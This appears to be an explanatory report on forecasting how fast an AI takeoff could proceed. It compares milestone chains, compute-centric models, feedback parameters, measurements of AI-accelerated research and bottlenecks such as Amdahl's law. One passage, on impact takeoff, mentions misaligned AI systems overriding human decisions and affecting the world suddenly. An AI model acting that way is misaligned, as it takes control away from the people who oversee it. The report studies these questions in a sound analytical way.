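# Forecasting AI takeoff: how many unknown factors are combined into one estimate

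## What an AI takeoff forecast estimates

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a stated level of ability to a much higher one. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last. AI systems can do AI research, so each generation of systems could speed up the research that produces the next. A change that would otherwise take decades might then take a few years or less.

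Early writers on AI takeoff relied mostly on verbal arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Paul Christiano argued for a slow one in *Takeoff speeds*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues describe both as qualitative arguments or oversimplified calculations, and offer a quantitative model alongside them.

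By November 2026, there were also measurements to debate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research inside the AI company Anthropic. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure describes the present pace. A forecast must also estimate whether that pace will hold and how long AI will need to reach some higher level.

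A milestone is a defined level of AI ability that marks the start, a stage or the end of a takeoff. A timeline is the date when AI reaches a milestone. Timelines and takeoff speeds can vary independently. For example, one forecaster may expect AI to automate all coding in 2028 and then need fifteen years to surpass the best humans at everything, while another expects full coding automation in 2045 and the remaining progress to take six months.

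Forecasters also disagree about how the arrival date of human-level AI is related to the length of the takeoff. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson links early arrival to a short takeoff. If human-level AI is easy to build, less progress is still needed, and developers still have plenty of room to raise their spending on it quickly. Kokotajlo is less sure, because the world would already have vast amounts of computing hardware when a late takeoff began.

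### Where the clock starts and stops

Every takeoff forecast needs a starting and an ending milestone, and forecasters choose different ones. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. He calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, while AI might already be transforming the economy by the time it reached 50%.

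The AI Futures Project instead measures takeoff from the Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence. An AC is an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional.

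Davidson and Lifland give similar probabilities for spans that start and end at different points. Davidson gave about 25% to a takeoff of under one year and 50% to one of under three. Lifland, in December 2025, gave 30% and 60%. Davidson's span ends at AI that matches human professionals, and he thinks superintelligence would probably follow within another year. No one knows where AC falls on his scale, since an AI that writes all of one company's code might be able to automate 10% of the world's cognitive tasks or 60% of them. Until that figure is known, the similar percentages are not evidence that the two men agree.

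Davidson's own numbers change when he moves the clock:

| Start | End | Davidson's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 100% of them | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3, 80% under 10 |
| AI could automate 20% of the tasks in AI research and development | 100% of them | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 |
| AI matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI very significantly surpasses them | Probably under 1 year |
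| People actually use AI for 20% of economic tasks | Over 95% of them | About 10 years |

All of these estimates come from one post and one view of the world. The takeoff period is longer when measured by AI research than by the whole economy because Davidson expects AI to automate its own field first. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, so the period measured by research starts earlier.

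The ten-year figure in the last row is for what he calls impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects, rather than capabilities takeoff, the growth of what AI can do. He holds this estimate only weakly, and it applies only to AI that does what people intend. Misaligned systems that overrode human decisions could affect the world very suddenly.

Economic measures track even later effects of AI. Davidson considered measuring how long GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Statisticians already measure GDP growth, but he noted that bottlenecks could hold it back even while AI abilities exploded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it transforms society. On their account, a researcher who predicts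 human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

The spans are easy to mix up, even for people who define terms carefully. Sarma and colleagues describe Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. That definition is close to the one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Davidson explicitly sets aside, and it covers a period that begins where Davidson's takeoff ends.

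### Quantities, decisions and design

Whichever span a forecaster picks, its length depends on things that nobody knows. Some of these are quantities, and better measurement can narrow their ranges. One is Anthropic's pace of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put it at about twice the historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. What used to be a year's progress would take a little over nine months at 1.3 times the historical rate and four months at 3 times. Another is the speed of adoption, for which precedents vary widely. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across US manufacturing trailed the first use of electricity by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

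Human decisions are harder to measure in advance, because people have yet to make them and may make them in response to the forecast. Davidson mentions several that could lengthen a takeoff. People may grow more worried about the risks once AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, and slow down on purpose. Workers and organisations that stand to lose their place will try to block deployment. Many people will hesitate to let AI run a government even if they have strong evidence that it is safe. (Slow adoption can therefore be a matter of engineering in one industry and of politics in the next.)

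A forecaster can put a probability on each decision or state which decision they are assuming. The second approach gives a conditional forecast, which holds only if the assumption is true. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Until then its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. In the project's November forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A SAR is roughly an AI that a company would rather have, working alone, than the world's best human researchers working without AI. By the time this forecast was published, Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for such a slowdown, so a reader who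 wants to know what will actually happen has to estimate how likely the assumption is to hold.

The remaining unknown is what kind of AI people will build, which determines the equation that describes its progress. Davidson assumes that developers will reach full automation by improving and scaling up today's machine-learning methods. This lets him measure the remaining distance in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If the decisive systems came from a new method instead, perhaps one that keeps learning on the job as people do, that distance might mean very little, and estimating it more carefully would not fix the forecast. Forecasters call this structural uncertainty. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that, for takeoff, disputes about how to model it mattered more at that stage than evidence about the values of the parameters.

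### Reading a distribution

A forecaster who does not know how long a takeoff will last can still assign a probability to each possible length. These probabilities add up to 100% and together form a probability distribution. Takeoff distributions tend to be lopsided because a takeoff's length cannot be negative but can be decades.

Take an invented case. A forecaster thinks that six months is the single most likely length, and gives one chance in ten to more than five years. If the curve has the common lognormal shape, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, those two judgements fix everything else:

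| Measure | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | One chance in ten that the takeoff is shorter | 4.5 months |
| Mode | The single most likely length | 6 months |
| Median | Even odds on either side | 16.5 months |
| Mean | The average length, weighted by probability | 27 months |
| 90th percentile | Nine chances in ten that the takeoff is shorter | 60 months |

In this forecast, the chance that takeoff lasts six months or less is only about 16%. If the forecast is right, someone who hears "most likely six months" and plans for six months has about a five-in-six chance of seeing a longer takeoff. The difference between mode and median has caused confusion over the dates in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

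Published distributions also have a longer tail toward slow takeoffs. Davidson's simulation for Open Philanthropy gives a median takeoff time of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5, assuming AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. The 90th percentile is 9.6 years above the median, while the 10th is 2.1 years below it.

Timelines can be even more lopsided. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for the arrival of AC. Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Because a tenth of his distribution lies beyond October 2070, its mean must fall in the second half of 2032 or later. If there is any chance that AC never arrives, the mean is not finite, which is a good reason to quote medians.

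Few people could draw a probability curve for the length of a takeoff from intuition, but Monte Carlo simulation can build one from smaller judgements. Suppose the length equals the distance to cover divided by the speed of progress, and the forecaster has a range for each. A computer picks a distance and a speed at random from those ranges, divides the distance by the speed, and records the result. A distance of 2 at a speed of 1 a year gives two years, and a distance of 6 at a speed of 0.5 a year gives twelve. After 10,000 rounds, the computer sorts the results from shortest to longest. The 5,000th is the median and the 1,000th is the 10th percentile. The spread of results reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about distance and speed. The simulation adds no evidence, and it leaves out uncertainty about the equation itself unless the forecaster also runs other equations.

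Many forecasters then adjust the result by hand for what the model leaves out, and call this their all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025, for example, Lifland's model gave a 43% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under three years. He raised this to 60%, largely because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### Why people ask for one number

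A distribution is hard to act on because planners have to decide how much preparation to fit into how many years. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of their recommended institutional preparation would have to happen far faster, or would come too late, if the leaders of AI companies who expect human-level AI within one to four years are right.

Safety rules need a point at which they apply. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who judged from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. A company has either crossed a threshold or not, but the estimate behind Cotra's judgement ranges from 1.3 to 3. Applying the rule therefore requires either choosing a figure from that range or rewriting the rule to apply once the probability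 of a crossing is high enough.

Policy makers want to know the effect of a measure, which requires two conditional forecasts, one with the measure and one without. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. The AI Futures Project revised its model in August 2026 partly to estimate how limits on computing power would affect the pace of AI progress.

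A single figure also hides how far apart two forecasters are. In that August update, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, 26 months before Lifland's. His 90th percentile was April 2030, and Lifland's was forty years later. Comparing only the medians would suggest broad agreement and miss the one-in-ten chance Lifland gave to a wait of more than four decades, assuming nobody slows the work down. Mowshowitz, on his newsletter thezvi, concludes from his own, similarly wide uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it lacks a fallback for the crucial events coming later.

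## Breaking a takeoff into parts that can be estimated

The length of a takeoff depends on how much research remains, how much AI speeds that research up, and how fast new ideas get harder to find. Researchers can study each of these separately, even though nobody has observed a takeoff. Some forecasters list milestones and estimate the work needed to get from each one to the next. Others write equations in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, and use a computer to simulate how this feedback loop develops.

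### A chain of milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) builds the takeoff estimate for the *AI 2027* scenario from a series of milestones. It assumes, as the scenario does, that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. This AI does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast, and it needs so little computing power that 5% of the company's total could run 30 copies for every human researcher. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which in this forecast must meet the same requirements for speed and number of copies. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which surpasses the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the company's median researcher. The last is superintelligence.

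For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long humans would need to cross it on their own, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of computing power. They also estimated a speed multiplier at each milestone, which is how many times faster AI software progress runs with AI's help than with humans alone. Dividing the human time by the multiplier gives the calendar time for a gap, and adding up the calendar times gives the length of the takeoff.

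In an invented example, humans would need 2, 3 and 4 years to cross three gaps, and AI multiplies their speed by 5, 15 and 50. The gaps then take 0.4, 0.2 and 0.08 years, a total of 0.68 years. Halving the first multiplier raises the total to 1.08 years, while halving the last raises it only to 0.76. The first gap contains 2 of the 9 human-years but takes up more than half of the calendar time, so a mistake about the weakest AI in the chain changes the total most. That AI will also be the first to exist, so forecasters will be able to measure it before the others.

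Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates were as follows:

| Gap | Years for humans alone (median and 80% interval) | Speed multiplier at start and end | Calendar time (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

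For the gap from SAR to SIAR, dividing 19 human-years by the starting multiplier of 25 gives 0.76 years, more than twice the figure in the table. The table's figure is lower because the AI keeps improving as it crosses the gap, which raises the multiplier from 25 towards 250. If the multiplier grows exponentially from a to b over a gap of G human-years, the crossing takes (G/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a) years. This formula gives 0.30 years for the gap from SAR to SIAR and 0.16 for the last gap, both in line with the published simulation. It gives 0.40 years for the first gap, where the simulated median is lower because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR.

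The three medians add up to about nine months, yet the median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. The medians of skewed distributions generally do not add up to the median of the total, and these distributions are very skewed, with the 90th percentile for superintelligence falling after 2100.

The inputs come mostly from judgement. To get the coder's multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a speedup of about 100 times in writing code. Other steps of research, such as waiting for experiments to finish, speed up much less and so limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). They then guessed how much a company could gain by concentrating its chips on its best project, running smaller experiments, wasting less and testing more at once, and lowered the estimate because identical AIs share the same blind spots. Multiplying these guesses gave 5.8, with a 90%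 range of 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5.

The same procedure gave a multiplier of 417 for a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and preferred two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24. The agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one, which they based on a survey of eight people. It is also a little awkward that the method they rejected for the SAR produced the coder's multiplier of 5, which affects the calendar time most. They acknowledge this problem and take it as a reason to think that 5 may be too high.

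The 19-year gap between a SAR and a SIAR was derived in a similar way. The estimate assumes that ten years of human research at the 2025 rate would be enough to automate the company's median researcher, and that another five would produce a SAR. That second step would increase the total stock of research by half, from 10 to 15. A SIAR is by definition two more jumps of that size away, so the stock has to grow by half twice more, to about 34, which takes another 19 years of research at the same rate. If the guess for the earlier step had been ten years instead of five, the stock would have had to double twice, from 20 to 80, and the gap would have been 60 years.

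The simulation drew the gaps at random but kept the multipliers fixed, so the intervals in the table leave out a large part of the uncertainty. It also assumed no growth in training compute, which biases the forecast toward a slow takeoff. The project consulted professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, who expected a slower takeoff. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to SAR, and three gave a year from SAR to SIAR.

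### Distance, speed and automation

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures the whole takeoff as a distance in effective compute instead of listing intermediate milestones. He then simulates how quickly developers would cover that distance.

His best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, so AI that can perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform a fifth of them. He considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. The evidence is thin and conflicting. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which suggests about five orders. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, and extrapolating that relationship ("heroically", as he puts it) to a brain ten times larger suggests only about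 two orders.

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, the computation a dollar buys, and the number of dollars spent. Because these factors multiply, their continuously compounded growth rates add. If software improves at 30% a year and spending rises at 20%, effective compute grows at 50% a year even if chips do not improve.

Davidson first estimated takeoff speed assuming that humans do all the research. At the start, developers can put a growing share of the world's AI chips into one training run, which helps raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Once that share reaches its limit, growth drops to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The average over the four orders of magnitude to be covered is about 0.5 a year, so takeoff takes eight years. A fuller simulation, with further bottlenecks on human investment, lengthened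 this to about twelve.

Davidson then let AI do part of the work. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, humans can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, which doubles output. Companies can also run so many AIs that far more gets done in the automated half than when humans did it, and Davidson guesses that this could multiply output by up to another factor of 4. Automating half of the tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 2 to 8. The range is 1.25 to 2 at 20% automation and 4 to 64 at 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late in the takeoff.

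Including automation cut his best-guess takeoff from twelve years to about five. Drawing the inputs at random lowered the median to four years, because the distance cannot be large in draws where human-level AI is easy to train. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy lowered it to about three.

The estimated length of takeoff depends heavily on how much training human-level AI requires. Davidson's central assumption was 10^36 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) using 2020 algorithms. He judged that 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run of the time, would not be enough to reach the start of takeoff, so the distance from there to human-level AI could be at most nine orders of magnitude. His best guess was four. If human-level AI requires 10^31 FLOP instead, the same argument makes four the maximum, and two would be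 a more natural guess. He estimated that human investment alone would cover two orders of magnitude in two to three years, compared with eight years for four.

The report is now partly out of date. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that computing power and algorithms had both advanced faster than Davidson expected. With the newer data, his model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, compared with around 2040 under his original settings.

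### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

Once AI does all of the research, better software lets the same chips do more research, but further improvements are harder to find because the easiest have already been made. Forecasters describe the balance between these effects with a returns parameter, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

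Suppose that research effort grows in step with software, so that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice as much AI labour. The next doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Twice as much research is now getting done each month, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long, or 2^(1/r − 1). The ratio is below one whenever r is above one. If the first doubling takes three months, the doublings work out like this:

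| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | All doublings, without end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | 74 months | No finite total |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months | No finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 32 days | 19 months | About 27 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months | About 10 months |

In the last column, the equation implies that software will improve without limit by a fixed date, which nobody expects to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such a date as a sign that some force missing from the equation must become dominant before then. The equation could still describe much of the rise, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off.

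One missing force is what the paper calls the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once, in which a person or an AI finds an improvement, trains a system with it and puts that system to work. If this time cannot shrink towards zero, software cannot become infinitely good by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. A minimum generation time also narrows the difference between the results for optimistic and pessimistic values of r. For example, if no doubling can take less than a month, ten doublings take nearly 14 months instead of 10 with r = 2, but still take about 19 with r = 1.2.

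Estimates of r fall on both sides of one. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is 4. They report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think r is probably near or below one once the need for data and experiments is taken into account. Erdil and Barnett think that even if r started above one, it would soon fall below it, and efficiency would increase less than tenfold in total.

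Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Davidson mostly looks at how much less compute today's algorithms need to match the performance of older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match today's performance. That number could be enormous, or infinite if the old algorithms could never match it. They compare this to a human chess champion, who would not catch up with the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. Davidson doubles his measured value to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is not enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related criticism of models in which AI improves only in efficiency. Such models describe a growing supply of AI labour, which need not be any more intelligent.

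The objection is reasonable, but it does not establish a value for r. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred theirs from their guess that humans would need five more years to get from an automated median researcher to a SAR. If they had guessed ten years, their r would fall from 4 to 2.3. Under the formula above, an r of 4 also means that each doubling takes 0.59 times as long as the last, but the AI Futures Project later summarised the same forecast with a ratio of about 0.7. The 4 is best read as a rough indication that they expect strong acceleration.

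### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, a feedback model with three stages. It keeps the milestones but calculates the time between them in a single simulation that also includes growth in computing power.

The first stage ends with the AC. To estimate when it will arrive, forecasters start with METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. They extend the trend in these measurements to the horizon they guess an AC would need. They then adjust for expected changes in the growth of computing power and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

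The second stage runs from AC to SAR. At this point AI still lacks research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot despite a limited supply of chips for experiments, if the first AC already has good taste, or if taste improves quickly as research proceeds.

In the third stage of the simulation, AI does all of the research. It advances to SIAR, then to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally to superintelligence. Some simulated takeoffs from SAR to superintelligence last a few months. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers add more computing power.

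Whether the takeoff fizzles depends largely on a number that plays the same role as r. The project estimates how long each doubling of the speed multiplier would take, relative to the last, if only research taste were improving. This combines estimates of how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which is about what r = 0.8 gives in the table above. Doubling times get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the April 2025 forecast.

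The project's central estimate moved from a loop that accelerates by itself to one that does not, mainly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old forecast implied a high rate. The new estimate is based on how quickly AI systems moved through the human range on various past measures. That is better evidence than a guess about human research years, though it still assumes that taste will improve the way other skills did. The project describes many of the remaining parameters as intuitive guesses.

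The resulting takeoffs are slower, but by less than one might expect. Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance of getting from AC to superintelligence in under a year, and a 38% chance of going from superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as the older forecast's median. Takeoff can be fast even without accelerating taste, because companies keep adding chips and automated coding continues to help a little. These additions also speed up many of the slow cases. In the older forecast, nothing else was growing when the loop failed, so progress could stall for decades, which made the range of outcomes wide.

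Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in these simulations. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in the old forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. This link is partly built into the model, because some parameters strengthen AI's contribution both before and after coding is automated, and because the project assumed that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too.

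The takeoff length in a feedback model can also be an input taken from another source. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how competition affects the pace of AI companies. Its simulated companies take 18 months to get from AC to TED-AI at full speed, and they reach the halfway point only after about 15 months because AI speeds up the research as it improves. But Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fits the other numbers to it, so the figure isn't an independent estimate of takeoff length.

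### How strong the loop is now

All of these models concern AI that does not exist yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating if companies stop adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and test for it by multiplying three numbers: the return to research (the same quantity as r), how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient. If the product is greater than one, progress speeds up without added staff or chips. The doubling times in the table above assume that the last two numbers multiply to one.

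They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the staff and chips used for research have both roughly tripled each year. (Davidson had assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years.) They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

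The missing number is how much each point adds to research productivity. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be to offset the growing difficulty of the next doubling, and get about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which is just enough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

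As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that they got four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so if nothing else grew, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, and their view that the engineers very probably overestimated the gain strengthens that conclusion.

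That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One of the studies they list estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1, and the threshold would drop to around 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than it used to, each unit of effort produces less progress than they assume. And in a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 2 to 4% a point, which is below the threshold even if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

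The writer Ramez Naam, also in September 2026, argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Under Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, it is too weak by a factor of about 1.7. Using METR's survey instead of Anthropic's raises that factor to between 3.5 and 7, so much of the apparent disagreement may depend on how much one trusts engineers' accounts of their own productivity. Both estimates predate METR's November report on Anthropic.

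Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from giving little measurable help to giving a great deal, so the latest points have probably added more than the early ones. In one comparison they cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

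Cunningham and colleagues leave money out of their calculation, while Davidson's model includes it. More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues also write down the condition for this larger loop, but putting numbers in it requires five more quantities, some of which have hardly any data. They concentrate on the software loop partly because they expect the economic one to be slower. Reinvested revenue can only strengthen the feedback, so AI progress could still accelerate even if the software loop alone falls short.

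Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either. AI may help with only some parts of an algorithm, and those parts may have little room left to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining parts.

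They also distinguish between the narrow abilities used to improve algorithms and the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could therefore become very good at optimising its own training while progress in less measurable work stays slow, perhaps for lack of data. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this when they estimated the step from SIAR to superintelligence, but they expected much of the skill to transfer to other fields, and treated mastering all of those fields as only about half as hard as getting from SAR to SIAR. If little transfers, AI might surpass the best AI researchers within months of automating coding and still take many years to surpass the best people in everything else.

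## Implementation speed: what limits the gain from faster research

If AI lets every researcher at a company work ten times as fast, the company's AI will still improve less than ten times as fast, because experiments need chips and time to run. The wider economy will respond more slowly still, because people have to release the new systems, approve them, learn to use them and build any equipment they require. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of the speedup is lost between research labour and AI progress, and how much more is lost between what AI can do and what people use it for.

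### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if 90% of a 100-hour job runs 100 times as fast, that part takes 0.9 hours and the unchanged part still takes 10 hours. The whole job then takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times as fast.

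| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Speeding up 99% of the work tenfold helps exactly as much as speeding up 90% of it a hundredfold. So once AI is fast, the number of tasks it can do matters more than its speed at any one of them.

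The forecast behind *AI 2027* ends with AI software progressing 2,000 times as fast as it would with humans alone. If one part in 2,000 of the work, or about an hour in a working year, stayed at human speed, the multiplier would be below 2,000. Critics have therefore described the scenario as a bet against Amdahl's law. In *When Decades Become Days*, Steve Newman points out that software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so AI would need many more abilities to automate even 80% of their work. That still would not make AI research five times faster, because progress also depends on chips and data.

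Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their milestones already include the bottleneck. A SAR, as they define it, can do everything the best human researchers do to improve AI, including whichever task would otherwise hold up the rest. It also works 30 times as fast. Even at a task where it was no better than a person, it would finish 30 times sooner, so none of the labour would stay at human speed. (Their superhuman coder covers only engineering, so Amdahl's law does apply to its multiplier of 5.)

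The hard tasks still affect how long it takes to build a SAR, but not what it can do afterwards. Anyone who pictured a narrower machine has reason to raise the estimate of four human-years between the superhuman coder and the SAR. Doubling it to eight would add about five months to the 13-month takeoff in the forecast.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same, but better researchers can choose more informative experiments. If AI's choice of experiments lets researchers learn three times as much from each one, progress can triple even though no experiment runs faster. Newman shows how such gains might multiply to a speedup of 2,500. AI might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that used to waste half of them, and need 25 times less computation per experiment. He considers any one of these a remarkable achievement. If each factor were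 half as large, the product would be about 156.

Lifland has offered a thought experiment in favour of very large multipliers. An AI company with only 300 researchers, all of ordinary ability, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than real ones would presumably fall far behind its rivals even with the same chips. If worse and slower researchers can slow progress that much, better and faster ones might speed it up by a similar factor. The speedup might be smaller, though, because a company that already keeps its chips busy with good experiments would gain less from better researchers than it would lose from worse ones.

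### Experiments need chips and time

Most of the AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time experiments take to run was the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up research. One said that tasks were already waiting for chips, so extra thinking would not bring enormous speedups.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses one in which research compute K and labour L produce research output:

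F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ equals 1, the equation becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps output, however much labour a company adds.

With equal weights and a fixed supply of compute, the equation gives these results:

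| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

At σ = 0.5 the equation is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. A forecaster who is unsure whether σ is 0.5 or 1 is unsure whether a hundredfold gain in labour doubles research output or multiplies it by ten.

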